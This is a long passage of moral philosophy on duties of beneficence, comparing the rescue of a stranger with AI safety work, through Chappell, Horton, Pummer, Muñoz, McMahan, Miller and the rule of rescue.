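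Floris imagines a generation that spends money on trivial comforts when it could have limited climate damage to people living two thousand years later. He thinks this generation wrongs those people by ignoring their claims, even if a later generation repairs the damage in time. He answers the objection that these people do not exist by calling them "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He argues that we can respect them now, just as we can respect a dead woman by carrying out her wishes because they were hers. He also follows Rahul Kumar in holding that we owe the duty to whoever is born, regardless of which particular individuals they are. He admits that this does not fully solve the non-identity problem.

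He argues that the duties are weaker because being an expected person matters only because being a person matters. He compares this with the opportunity to educate a poor community, which is less valuable than educating it because the opportunity is valuable for the sake of the education. On his view, present people therefore come first when the interests at stake are equal. A generation that must choose between preventing severe climate damage in the distant future and feeding malnourished people now should feed them if the two interests are equally weighty, but it may not choose trivial comforts over preventing the damage.

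The step from derived value to weaker rights is questionable. One could hold that a person who may never exist has a weaker claim only because her existence is uncertain. If she is practically certain to exist, it is hard to see what else would weaken her claim.

Floris's account also fits climate change better than extinction. The rights he mentions, such as rights to a sustainable environment and to sufficient resources, are rights to decent conditions for people who will live. If AI killed everyone, no later people would live in bad conditions, and he does not argue that expected persons have a right to be born. But Floris gives no reason to discount the claims of the people alive today whom AI would kill. In the running case, they have the same moral status as the stranger.

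We have the least latitude in choosing whom to help when the alternative to helping is causing harm. Unruh says that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit. *Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this to argue that it is fairly uncontroversial that we should protect future generations from harms we would otherwise cause ourselves. A company that builds a dangerous AI system cannot defend itself by pointing to its donations to a food bank, because the duty not to endanger people is not a duty of beneficence. Maria has no part in building such systems, so by lowering the risk she would only be helping.

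### The button at the pond

Chappell tests the limited view of beneficence with a version of Singer's pond in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and the agent's finger already rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. He lifts his finger without pressing the button and explains that the rescue would not have advanced music, the cause he is committed to. Nobody would find this decent. Chappell infers that every person's interests give us at least some reason to help, whatever our own commitments. Unruh says that we need not choose what is best for others even when this is "not particularly costly". Chappell suggests reading that phrase as "literally costless", which makes the view look much worse.

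Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only the first button pressed will work. Some people may now think it permissible to support the arts and let the person drown. Finally, he changes the life-saving button so that it prevents an entire genocide. Choosing the arts would then be clearly indecent. He would let people favour causes close to their hearts to some extent, but concludes that this permission must give way when enough is at stake.

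A defender of latitude can reply that the duty of easy rescue is separate from beneficence, and stricter. We may choose between helping the hospice and the food bank, but anyone who can save a drowning person by moving a finger must do it. This explains the first case without any general duty to do what is best. It also explains the genocide case, because pressing that button is an easy rescue of a great many people. The defender will probably also say that nobody may support the arts while a person drowns. That makes her less permissive than Chappell about the middle case, but she should be content with that difference.

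We can test whether the reply covers AI risk by changing the button again. Suppose that pressing it lowers by one in a billion the chance that all 8 billion people die, and that doing so requires no sacrifice and prevents no other good. Refusing to press it would be almost as bizarre as letting the swimmer drown. So the defender should admit that a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe can create a duty when there is no reason not to take it.

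However, this concession does not decide the running case. Chappell's last case sets the arts against a rescue that is sure to prevent a genocide. In the running case, one button saves the stranger's life, and the other offers a rescue that will almost certainly fail. One can agree with Chappell about the genocide and still think that a person may choose either button.

The view that we may choose whom to help becomes harder to accept as the difference we can make grows. If the AI button lowered the risk by a whole percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. Few people would think we could then press either button, and an official who passed up such a chance to help at a food bank would have done something terrible. A defender of the view could reply that a one percent chance of saving everyone is a real prospect of rescue, so the duty of easy rescue applies instead.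 Or she could say that our latitude to choose shrinks as the stakes rise. Both replies are reasonable, but each requires her to give up part of her view.

If the duty of easy rescue applies at a one percent chance, she needs to explain why it does not apply at one in a billion. She cannot appeal to the size of the chance alone, because she has already admitted that we must press the button when doing so requires no sacrifice. If instead our latitude to choose whom to help shrinks, the number of people at stake affects what beneficence requires. She then cannot reject the stakes-sensitivity argument merely by saying that beneficence is limited, and has to argue that the stakes in a particular choice are too low. She can plausibly argue this when the choice is between eight expected lives and one. It would be harder in Maria's case, because a Saturday morning at a food bank does not usually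 save a life.

The defender of this view has a good reason not to treat all AI safety work as easy rescue. Because AI risk remains after each contribution, the strict duty of rescue would apply again every day and soon leave us little freedom to choose whom to help. This is a reason for caution about extending the duty, but it does not show that any single contribution is optional.

### What a good person would do

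Chappell's other reply does not depend on whether there is a duty. Even if Unruh is right that Maria may stay at the food bank, Maria might still want to know what she has most reason to do. Chappell thinks a good person asks this question because she wants to act well, not just do the minimum required. Other things being equal, doing more good is better than doing less. If we read "ought" in this more ambitious sense, as what we have most reason to do, he says the main premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument is beyond dispute.

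Unruh writes that if helping the present generation and helping future ones both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the future stakes make, and protecting the future seems to be just one of many ways to fulfil the duty of beneficence. Chappell finds this puzzling, because high stakes could make a great difference to which optional act is better, and most people who choose between charities want to choose well.

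Chappell makes a similar point about requiring reasons. Unruh may accept that there is always some reason to do more good, but hold that this reason only justifies helping and does not require it. Chappell thinks it is a mistake to give such a reason less weight when deciding what to do, just as a man who is free to spend his inheritance as he likes can still spend it foolishly.

Chappell seems to be right on this point, but by falling back on what a good person would do, his reply stops defending the claim Greaves and her co-authors made, that protecting the long-term future is morally required and not merely admirable. Unruh can agree that Maria would do better to join the AI group and still deny that she wrongs anybody by staying where she is.

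She might also doubt that Maria would do better. *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* defends autonomy-based permissions to choose between options that have different valuable features. Feeding one's neighbours and protecting humanity from AI are valuable in quite different ways, so Maria might have such a permission. But the essay also holds that we constantly face reasons with requiring force to help distant strangers. On that account, autonomy counters a general demand to help, much as an exemption does, and a defender of Unruh's view could accept the permission only by explaining it differently.

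Riedener's example of Kaya goes further and suggests that choosing the lesser good can be admirable. Kaya is a rising politician in Eritrea who knows from experience how much a lack of schooling holds people back, and she is exceptionally good at improving schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her earnings to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics out of concern for her fellow Eritreans, she is not being selfish, and many people would think less of her if she left. Commitments like hers are part of what makes someone a good person, and they would be worth little if she dropped them whenever a slightly better opportunity came along.

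Riedener adds that this holds at least if the difference in the good she could do isn't too vast. Kaya could have done slightly more good by choosing differently, whereas someone who saves the stranger in the running case gives up seven lives in expectation. If the stranger is the rescuer's neighbour, or if the rescuer has spent years working in the local hospital, her choice may still be as admirable as Kaya's. If she has no such tie or commitment to local aid, Kaya's example doesn't support her choice. Her only defence is then that she was free to choose, which may be true but gives her no reason to prefer the stranger.

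## The view that optional help must be effective

Suppose the person in the running case could have kept her time and money without doing wrong. She gives them up to save the stranger, although the same sacrifice would have saved eight people in expectation if she had put it toward AI safety work. Defenders of latitude think she owed nobody more than this. Others accept a conditional requirement of effectiveness, which says that anyone who makes an optional sacrifice to help must help as much as that sacrifice allows. On this view she could have kept her time and money, but if she gives them up, she must choose the AI safety work, provided it does more good.

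The requirement appeals to people who find Singer too demanding, because it never increases the sacrifice anyone has to make. But it is also odd, because it implies that helping somebody can be wrong even when helping nobody is allowed.

### Two children in a collapsing building

Most of the discussion goes back to a case Joe Horton published in 2017. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one child, save both, or do nothing. The building would crush her arms whether she saved one or both. In the version in Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, the passer-by would hold open a small escape route for one child or, perhaps by reaching a little higher, a bigger one for both.

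A woman can save one or both of two children, but she would lose both arms either way. It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because losing both arms is a huge sacrifice, but wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Derek Parfit described a similar choice earlier, in 1982, in which someone can save either one or both of a stranger's arms by making the same great sacrifice.

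Suppose the passer-by is a bad person who dislikes one of the children. She is willing to lose her arms to save the other child, but she will not save both. Her remaining options are to do nothing, which is permissible, or to save one child, which is wrong. If people ought to do what is permissible rather than what is wrong, she ought to let both children die. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) reports that Horton found this implausible, since surely the best moral view would not discourage her from saving the one child. He called the puzzle the all-or-nothing problem.

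Horton defended the principle that leads to this conclusion with an everyday example. One may pay somebody a compliment or keep quiet, but it would be wrong to insult him, so a person who isn't going to pay the compliment ought to keep quiet. But in a rescue, the same principle can require letting someone die. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, imagines a racist who can save a white person alone or save both her and a black person, at the same great personal sacrifice. He is willing to save the white person but would rather let her die than save the black person too. If he must not save her alone, she dies because of his attitudes, and McMahan cannot believe that morality requires that.

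A similar problem arises for AI risk. Suppose a donor, Paul, would happily give £10,000 to his local hospital but thinks AI safety work is far-fetched and will never fund it. If it is wrong for him to give to the hospital but permissible to buy a car, then persuading him of the conditional requirement may give him a reason to buy the car.

### What to do if one will not save both

Horton's own solution makes the passer-by's duty depend on what she is willing to do. If she is unwilling to lose her arms for anyone, she may save nobody. If she is willing to lose them for one child, she cannot use the loss of her arms to justify abandoning the other, so she ought to save both. If she isn't going to save both, she ought to do the next best thing and save one. Since she is willing to lose her arms, doing nothing is not permissible for her, so the principle gives her no reason to prefer it to saving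 one.

Horton's view implies that nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of helping, because anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, and that willingness made it a duty. Pummer thinks we might be able to accept this, since the willingness itself could go beyond duty. He is more troubled by a comparison between two people who keep their arms. One was willing throughout to lose them but loved them too much to go ahead, while the other was never willing at all. On Horton's view, only the willing person did anything wrong, which seems unfair to her.

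Pummer instead rejects the principle behind the problem, using a case he calls Hot Death. An agent can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same hundred and also prevents a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop the agent into a pit of red-hot coals, and he will die in agony. He is permitted to do nothing. It would be wrong to press the button that saves only the hundred, because the other child would lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to conclude that if he isn't going to save the foot, he ought to let the hundred children die.

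Pummer proposes that the agent has a conditional permission, which is a permission to do one thing given that she isn't going to do another. Philosophers already accept conditional duties of this kind. Someone who is going to commit a murder ought to do it gently rather than brutally, but it doesn't follow that he ought to murder gently. Similarly, if the passer-by isn't going to save both children, she may save one, but it doesn't follow that she may save one unconditionally. His full view is that she ought to save both or neither, but if she isn't going to save both, she may save one or neither.

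This sensibly implies that it is wrong for Paul to choose the hospital over more effective AI safety work, but that he may give to the hospital if he is never going to fund that work. Nobody should then tell him to buy the car instead.

Pummer allows that some wrongful ways of helping may lack even a conditional permission. Suppose that by losing both her arms a rescuer could save either a child's left arm, or that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm might be so disrespectful to the dying child that it is worse than doing nothing. Paul's gift is different because he doubts that the AI safety work would help anyone, whereas the rescuer ignores a child who is dying in front of her.

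Conditional permissions still leave a question about how a wrong act can be no worse than a permissible one. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains this by separating reasons, which can make an act a duty, from prerogatives, which only help to justify it. He gives the following strengths for the three options in the building:

| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
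| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When there are only two options, one defeats the other, and is obligatory, if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for the other combined. Saving both children therefore defeats saving one, by 10 to 5, but it does not defeat doing nothing, for which the reasons and prerogatives total 11. So saving one child is the only wrong option, even though there is more reason to do it than to do nothing, by 5 to 1. The passer-by's prerogative allows her to refuse to lose her arms, but it does not justify leaving the second child behind if she does lose them.

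Muñoz thinks the principle that wrong acts are always worse than permissible ones looks true because people imagine every act on a single scale from worst to best, with acts above a certain point being permissible. If permissibility depends on two independent factors, there is no such scale. He finds the same pattern in exploitation. Bob needs $1,000 to save his eyesight, and an employer offers it in return for 100 days of sweatshop labour. It seems permissible for the employer to keep the money and wrong to make the offer, although Bob would gladly accept it.

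In *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, Tucker wants to keep the principle that permissible acts are better than wrong ones. He argues that to rank one act above another is to recommend it, and that morality would be divided against itself if it forbade an act while recommending it over a permissible alternative. He therefore treats Horton's case as one in which the ranking reverses. Saving one child is better than doing nothing when those are the passer-by's only options, but if she can also save both, saving only one becomes wrong and therefore worse than doing nothing.

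Even so, Tucker does not advise her to do nothing when she refuses to save both. Without that option, the other two are both conditionally permissible, and saving the child is again the better one. His advice to Paul would therefore be at least as favourable to the hospital as Pummer's. They disagree about how to compare the acts before Paul or the passer-by has ruled anything out, and there Muñoz's answer is easier to believe. In Hot Death, Tucker has to rank letting a hundred children die above saving them, just because the agent could also have saved a foot. He can say that he is ranking choices, not results, but that is still a strange ranking to recommend.

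McMahan suggests that saving only one child might be wrong without being impermissible, though he isn't confident that this is coherent. In *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, Wang (2024) considers none of the proposed solutions fully satisfactory. But someone defending the conditional requirement needs only one solution that avoids the absurd advice, and Pummer's does.

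### Whether it is wrong to save only one

One can also escape the problem by denying that saving only one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends this answer on the grounds that people may go part of the way towards helping others without going all the way. If that is true, there is no reason to think the passer-by should do nothing rather than save one child. The view would also undermine effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with what they give. The paper defends a similar permission for sacrifices people make for their own benefit, so someone who gives up a lot to improve her health need not improve it as much as she could.

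But the second child in the building does seem to have a complaint, whereas a person who makes poor use of a sacrifice for her own health wrongs nobody else. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argued in a talk that the rescuer's prerogative protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she gives them up, she has a duty to rescue both children, and she wrongs the second child if she leaves him. If his parents asked why she had not reached a little higher, she would have no answer. Conditional permissions solve the puzzle without denying that he is wronged, so it seems better to accept that saving only one child is wrong.

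The claim that it is okay to choose a less effective way of helping is more plausible when the more effective act would help different people. Someone who pays for a stranger's operation instead of funding AI safety work has not left anyone to die for no reason, because the stranger would have died without the operation.

### From the building to charity

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, defend the conditional requirement for charity, arguing that if someone is going to give, she ought to give to the charity that would do the most good with her gift. They rely on cases such as a choice between sacrificing an arm to save one stranger and sacrificing it to save five.

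Pummer discusses a version of the building case with six children, in which the passer-by can lose her arms to save either one child or the other five. He admits that saving the one is less obviously wrong here than in Horton's case, because that child dies if she saves the five. But if neither rescue required a sacrifice, it would be wrong to save one child rather than five, other things being equal, and Pummer thinks that adding the same sacrifice to both rescues makes no difference. Applying this to donations, he says it would be incredible if it were wrong to lose one's arms saving a few nearby strangers instead of many, but fine to give money in a way that saves a few distant strangers instead of many.

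One might object that people may use their own resources as they please, even when an alternative would require no greater sacrifice. Pummer replies that any such prerogative is limited and seems too weak to justify saving one person instead of many. That is plausible for a rescue, where the rescuer would need a very good reason to save the one person. But donors often have reasons for their preferences, and McMahan thinks this makes a difference.

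McMahan discusses Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire who left most of her fortune to a charitable trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. He doubts that she was morally entitled to most of the money, but assumes that she could have kept some of it without doing wrong. The question is whether she had to spend that part on people if she gave it away. He notes that she differed from Parfit's agent in two ways. Helping people would have been worse for the dogs, so her failure to help people was not gratuitous. She also cared about dogs, so helping people instead would have been a further sacrifice for her.

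Neither difference settles the matter, as McMahan shows with a case from Shelly Kagan. Someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry out only one of them. She saves the bird. Saving the child would have been worse for the bird, and she may love birds, but she has clearly acted wrongly even if she had no duty to go in. McMahan attributes this to the fact that she has already taken the risk. Once she is inside, she has a duty to save the child because doing so requires almost no further sacrifice.

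McMahan then moves the child to another part of the building, near a different entrance, and gives the rescuer time to go in only once. She must now choose between the child and the bird before she takes the risk, while she can still refuse it altogether, so his explanation no longer shows that saving the bird is wrong. He thinks most charitable giving is like this, because donors choose a charity before they give. He is sympathetic to effective altruism and describes his conclusion as disappointing. Even he finds it counterintuitive that she may run in for the bird when the child's entrance is no more dangerous.

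There are good reasons to resist the conclusion. In Muñoz's version of Horton's case, the passer-by decides which escape route to open before the building crushes her arms, and leaving the second child still seems wrong. A defender of McMahan could say that the second child's death is gratuitous, whereas the child at the other entrance dies so that the bird can live. But McMahan also worries that his argument has implausible implications elsewhere. Suppose someone can defend a victim in two equally effective ways, only one of which would injure the attacker. Both require the same sacrifice, which is large enough to make the defence optional. McMahan's argument seems to imply that choosing the harmful way is not impermissible when the choice comes before any sacrifice. It is hard to believe that the order of choice and sacrifice could matter so much.

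Even if it does matter, some donors are in the position of the woman already inside the burning building. A person who has put £10,000 into a fund that can only pay it to charities has already given up the money, and a foundation's staff never owned the money they give out. So neither can say that funding AI safety work would cost them £10,000. On McMahan's explanation, they may have to choose the more effective charity even though an ordinary donor need not.

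### Who has a claim to help

The charity version of the requirement also depends on what counts as doing more good. Under Horton and Pummer's principle of Costless Good, it is wrong to accept a cost to promote one good when one could promote a greater good at the same cost. This principle applies far beyond rescue, so a patron of the arts would have to support the orchestra or museum that benefits its public most. And if many small pleasures can add up to a greater good than the relief of one person's agony, someone who gives up her afternoon to free Jones in the transmitter room should instead have spent it entertaining a large enough number of football fans.

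Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, calls this kind of reasoning "half-hearted non-consequentialism". He thinks Pummer and Horton begin by assuming that people should always do the most good, and then allow exceptions, mainly because of the sacrifice required of the agent. If sacrifice is the excuse, people have no excuse when two options require the same sacrifice. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist instead starts with particular people's claims and the duties that correspond to them. The passer-by may not simply leave one child behind, because the children in the building have claims to rescue. Nobody has a claim to a better museum, so we can't infer from rescue cases how the patron should spend her money.

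Sinclair allows that a version of the argument might work where people do have claims, but he expects its conclusions to be much more limited. It would rely on extensive duties to rescue individuals, which many people dispute, and it might not always require saving the greater number when people's claims conflict.

Horton and Pummer also give a less controversial principle, Costless Aid, that fits Sinclair's approach better. It holds that people have a claim to aid when their situation is bad enough and one could improve it enough, and that it is wrong to make a sacrifice to satisfy one set of claims when an equal sacrifice would satisfy a weightier set. So the football fans have no claim against Jones, and the five strangers have a weightier set of claims than the one stranger does.

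It is unclear how to apply Costless Aid to AI risk. Most of the 8 billion people in the running case are not badly off today, and the AI safety work improves each person's chance of survival by only one in a billion. If we judge by their present condition and prospects, they have no claim to that improvement, while the stranger has a claim to rescue. But if a catastrophe is coming, they are all about to die, and work that prevented it would benefit each of them as much as rescue would benefit the stranger. So before the principle can favour AI safety work, its defenders must say how a claim depends on the chance that help will succeed.

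### A certain rescue or a 1 percent chance

In Horton's case, the passer-by knows what each act will achieve. Suppose instead that by losing her arms she can either save one child, Ann, for certain or have a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 other people. The risky attempt would save ten people in expectation. Variations on this choice help show what the conditional requirement implies.

Suppose she could save Ann for certain and, without any extra sacrifice, also give a boy named Ben a 1 percent chance of survival. It would be wrong to save Ann without giving Ben that chance, for much the same reason that it is wrong to leave the second child in the building. So a small chance can be enough for the requirement to apply, at least when nobody loses anything by it.

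Now suppose she has to choose between saving Ann and sending a boat to 1,000 people on a sinking ship. The boat has room for ten of them, and a lottery will decide who gets on. Each passenger has a 1 percent chance of surviving, but ten will certainly survive. Most people who think she must save five children rather than one will think she must send the boat.

Finally, suppose the boat has room for all 1,000 passengers, but there is a 99 percent chance that it will sink before it reaches them. Each passenger again has a 1 percent chance of survival, but now they all survive or all die together. Most likely, the passer-by loses her arms, Ann dies and no passenger survives. Many people who would send the boat with ten places would hesitate to send this one.

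Each passenger's chance is the same in both cases, so someone who would send only the boat with ten places cannot justify this by saying that a 1 percent chance is too small to matter. She has to give weight to the chance of saving anybody at all. She could consistently refuse to send either boat if she accepts the partially aggregative views that Heikkinen describes, because a 1 percent chance of rescue may be too weak a claim to compete with Ann's. But she would then have to let ten people die to save one. Unless she accepts that, each person's small chance in the running case isn't enough to explain why someone may save the stranger.

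Defenders of the conditional requirement can extend it to risky rescues by assuming that the strength of a reason to attempt a rescue is proportional to its chance of success, and that reasons to save different people add up. The reason to try to save the 1,000 passengers is then ten times as strong as the reason to save Ann, and in the running case the reason to help the 8 billion people is eight times as strong as the reason to help the stranger. Neither assumption follows from Horton's case or from the choice between one child and five, where every rescue is certain to succeed. People who agree about those two cases may still disagree about whether to give up saving Ann for a chance to save the passengers.

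If someone who dislikes such gambles thinks the certain rescue is *better*, so that saving Ann does more good once we take the risk into account, then the conditional requirement favours Ann. At equal cost, it would be wrong to send the boat that will probably sink, and in the running case it would be wrong to do the AI safety work. If she instead wants people to be free to choose either, she has to argue that preferring certainty is a permissible attitude to risk but not a required one.

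### When the requirement rules out local aid

The options must also require comparable sacrifices before one can conclude that the person in the running case is not permitted to save the stranger. The running case stipulates that the sacrifices are equal, but in practice they often differ. A retired nurse may enjoy volunteering at a hospice and find reading about AI policy miserable, so an hour of reading would be a greater sacrifice for her than an hour of volunteering. Money is easier to compare, although a donor may have to give up a cause she cares about.

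A small difference in cost need not release anyone from the requirement to make optional help effective. In *Supererogation and Optimisation*, Christian Barry and Seth Lazar discuss a view they call Symmetry. On this view, if someone would have to bear a cost to provide a benefit when nothing else is at stake, she must also bear that cost on top of an optional sacrifice when it would add the same benefit. For example, if people must ruin their shoes to save a drowning child, then someone who is going to lose her arms to save one child must also ruin her shoes to save another. A donor might therefore have to support AI safety work if it does more good, even if she finds it slightly less satisfying to support. Barry and Lazar contrast Symmetry with Disconnection, which rejects the requirement to make optional sacrifices as effective as possible.

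The requirement also applies only if the person has no good reason of her own to favour the stranger. Horton makes an exception for people with adequate personal reasons to prefer the less effective option, and Pummer treats special connections as permitting reasons. Muñoz's method gives a rough idea of how strong such a reason would have to be. If the reason to save the stranger has a strength of 1 and the reason to do the AI safety work has a strength of 8, she needs a prerogative of at least 7 to justify saving the stranger. A wish to save her own brother would surely be strong enough, but a general fondness for her town probably would not. If the AI safety work were only slightly more effective than saving the stranger, a modest attachment to the local hospital would be enough.

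If she meets all these conditions and the reasons add up in proportion to the chances, she is not permitted to choose the stranger, even though she was free to keep her time and money. If she rejects the AI safety work because she thinks the chance is too small, she still might not be free to give locally. Suppose she could give £10,000 either to a charity that will almost certainly save four people overseas or to her local hospital, which could save one person with it. That choice involves no gamble. Pummer holds that someone who could save one, two or three children at the same sacrifice, or save none, and who will not save all three, may save two or none, but not one. Similarly, a donor who rules out AI safety work ought to give to the overseas charity or keep her money, unless she has some special reason to help the hospital.

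## The view that people in present peril come first

In the running case, the stranger is about to die, whereas most of the 8 billion people whom the AI safety work would protect are healthy today and may never need protection. Many people think rescue comes before prevention for this reason. If they are right, someone who saves the stranger can justify her choice without appealing to her freedom to choose or to a special attachment, because the stranger has the first claim on her help.

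### A duty that arises from an encounter

David Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that rescue is a distinct duty of justice. The person in danger has a right to be rescued, and others may enforce it. For example, if a strong swimmer sits on a beach watching somebody drown, a bystander who cannot swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. People generally may not enforce ordinary humanitarian duties in this way.

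Miller denies that the duty to rescue people in present peril is just one case of a wider duty to prevent harm. He imagines a relief worker who passes a drowning child while hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine, where the operation will stall without him. Miller thinks he must stop, even if more people will certainly die because he missed the plane. The relief operation is far more likely to save lives than the AI safety work in the running case, so on this view somebody who comes across the stranger must save him, even if that means giving up the AI safety work.

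It is harder to explain why the duty falls on whoever is close by. Miller agrees with Singer that distance has no moral importance in itself, so he looks for things that usually accompany closeness. A person in danger often depends entirely on one passer-by, because nobody else both knows about him and can reach him in time. The two usually meet, perhaps exchanging words or looks, and it would be appalling to walk away after that. Miller also thinks that because people claim authority over the space around their bodies, they must take some responsibility for what happens in it.

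The argument about personal space is the least convincing, since a bather a hundred yards out is not in anybody's personal space. Miller replies that the space can stretch in an emergency, but this seems to assume the duty that personal space is supposed to explain. The other two features are more plausible, but they can also occur at a distance. A drone operator might spot someone in peril through a remote camera and have the only drone in the area. Miller is willing to extend the duty to such exceptional cases.

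Miller otherwise keeps the duty narrow. Few people often find themselves beside someone who needs rescuing, and he counts this in the duty's favour, because a duty to save everyone we could might take over our lives. Nobody has to go looking for people to rescue. Someone who detours to avoid a dangerous stretch of river shows a flaw in his character but doesn't wrong the people he would have met there. A rescuer who can reach only one of two victims fulfils the duty by saving either.

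The duty is so narrow that it rarely covers local aid. The person in the running case owes the stranger a rescue if he has collapsed on the pavement in front of her. But if she would save him by sending money to a hospital, she never meets him, and he doesn't depend on her alone. Miller says that Singer cannot simply extend the duty of rescue to global poverty, and it would be just as hard to extend it to a hospital appeal across town. On Miller's account, an AI researcher should stop for a drowning child on her way to work, but the duty doesn't require a donor to prefer the hospital.

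### The rule of rescue

Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for people's strong sense that they must save an identifiable person who is about to die, whatever the cost. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, treats it as the moral claim that saving people in need here and now can justify spending a great deal, even when the same money would prevent more deaths if spent differently. The rule favours identified victims, people we can already pick out as needing help, over statistical victims, people who will die if nobody takes precautions but whom we cannot pick out in advance.

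In 2010, for example, 33 men were trapped 700 metres down a Chilean copper and gold mine. Their rescue took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million, and Chile's president said every peso was well spent. Few people would have wanted the government to stop drilling and spend the money on making other mines safer, even if that would have saved more miners.

Verweij thinks sympathy explains this reaction but does not justify it, since we sympathise more easily with some people than with others who need help just as much. He bases a limited defence of the rule on solidarity. When a mining town refuses to give up on its trapped men, it treats the threat to them as a threat to everyone, and standing together like this is part of what makes it a community. A government that abandoned the men to fund safety inspections would damage this valuable solidarity as well as letting the men die.

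This is a good reason to keep drilling, but it applies only to a limited range of cases. Verweij himself says that it works poorly for patients with rare diseases, because a town seldom sees their illness as a disaster for the town. He also worries that solidarity favours people who are popular or who clearly belong, and concludes that health services should not follow the rule of rescue. For the same reasons, solidarity gives the person in the running case little reason to prefer a stranger she has no connection with. It might also support some AI safety work, since people can stand together against a danger that threatens all of them, though they do this more readily when the danger is acute and the victims are identifiable.

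Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, reject the rule altogether. They discuss Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, refused to pay for his bone marrow transplant. Television coverage caused an outcry in Oregon, but the legislature eventually decided to insure more people rather than pay for expensive treatments for a few. Rulli and Millum argue that a child like Coby isn't special because people know his name, since one must save a drowning child whose name one doesn't know. They also deny that he is special because he is close and easy to single out, since the same is true of malnourished children on the streets of Calcutta, and most people regard giving to them as charity. They conclude that an "identifiable" victim is merely one whose need people notice, which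 is no reason to favour him.

They do accept an individual duty of easy rescue, but think philosophers have left both its force and its scope unclear. Its force is how much sacrifice it can require. Many people think it can require pushing an expensive sports car into the path of a train to save a child on the tracks. Its scope is the range of people it covers. A malaria researcher in Africa who can cheaply treat a sick child in her study could just as cheaply treat children outside it, and someone in another country could send the same amount of money to treat them. Unless something limits the scope, small duties of rescue soon add up to an enormous one.

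Rulli and Millum think it helps to ask who is doing the rescuing. A government has duties to its whole population, so it should pay for rescues that do a lot of good for their cost and sometimes refuse very expensive ones. Firefighters and doctors have taken on stricter duties than other people, but mainly to the people their job covers. A doctor may therefore fight for her patient's transplant even if the health service is right to refuse it. Duties like these give some people in the running case a reason to choose one side. A nurse may put her patients before AI safety work, and an official responsible for AI safety should not neglect it to raise money for a hospital. These duties give no guidance to a donor who has neither job.

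### Varying one feature at a time

A trapped miner differs in several ways from a miner whom a future safety inspection would save. We know who the trapped miner is, he will die soon unless he is rescued, the whole risk falls on him, and the roof has already collapsed. To find out which differences matter, we have to vary them one at a time.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tried to do this for people's actual judgements. They asked 127 people, mostly students, about pairs of dangers that differed in one respect. Eighty-six rated how important it was to deal with each danger, without seeing the two as a pair, and the other 41 compared them side by side. Such answers help to show what prompts the intuition in favour of rescue, though they don't establish what is right.

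*Knowing who the victim is.* In one pair of cases, the person injured in a road accident was either unnamed or a young secretary on her way to visit her parents. Eight people rated the secretary's rescue as more important, 13 the unnamed person's, and 64 rated both the same. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an influential experiment with 2,003 participants and found no support for the idea that people give more to a single identified victim. However, in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been chosen at random, even without learning anything about them.

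It is hard to see why knowing a victim's identity should matter morally, whatever its psychological effect. If one of forty miners is trapped and nobody knows which one, the rescuers have as much reason to dig as they would if they knew his name. Verweij describes an unfair result of giving priority to known patients. If a health service sets aside money only for people who already need an expensive treatment, somebody who falls ill just after the decision will go without it.

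*Nearness in time.* Suppose two people are sealed in separate rooms. Gas will fill one room in an hour and the other in a year. The person in the second room is a year younger, so both would die at the same age. A rescuer can open only one room today, and her key won't work after that. She seems to have no reason to prefer the person whose room will fill first. If the key would still work next month, she should open the first room now and come back for the second. So her choice should depend on whether she or anybody else will have another chance to help. The difference a rescue makes already takes later helpers into account.

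*Whether the threat has begun.* Jenni and Loewenstein described a woman who would die from a toxic pesticide unless somebody found her quickly. In one version she had already been exposed and needed treatment, and in the other she was camping beside a field that was about to be sprayed. If people cared more about threats that have begun, they should have favoured the exposed victim. But those who compared the cases side by side had no clear preference. Twelve favoured the exposed victim, 24 thought it more important to find the camper, and 50 rated the two equally. It seems right to treat the cases alike, since each woman will die unless someone finds her, and it matters little whether the poison is already in her body.

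People did prefer to reduce risks that were concentrated in a small group. One programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular road junction, and another would save 25 of the roughly 50,000 people who die each year on American roads. Forty-four people rated the junction programme higher and only 13 rated it lower. When people compared the two side by side, they still favoured the junction by 21 to 3, so they seem to endorse the preference on reflection. But Jenni and Loewenstein point out that we can often make the group at risk larger or smaller just by describing it differently. It would make little sense to treat a disease that kills every member of a vulnerable tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of everybody.

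Of the four features, then, only the concentration of risk both affects people's judgements and is somewhat plausible as a moral reason. It is also the sharpest difference between the stranger, who faces certain death, and the 8 billion.

### Many small reductions in risk

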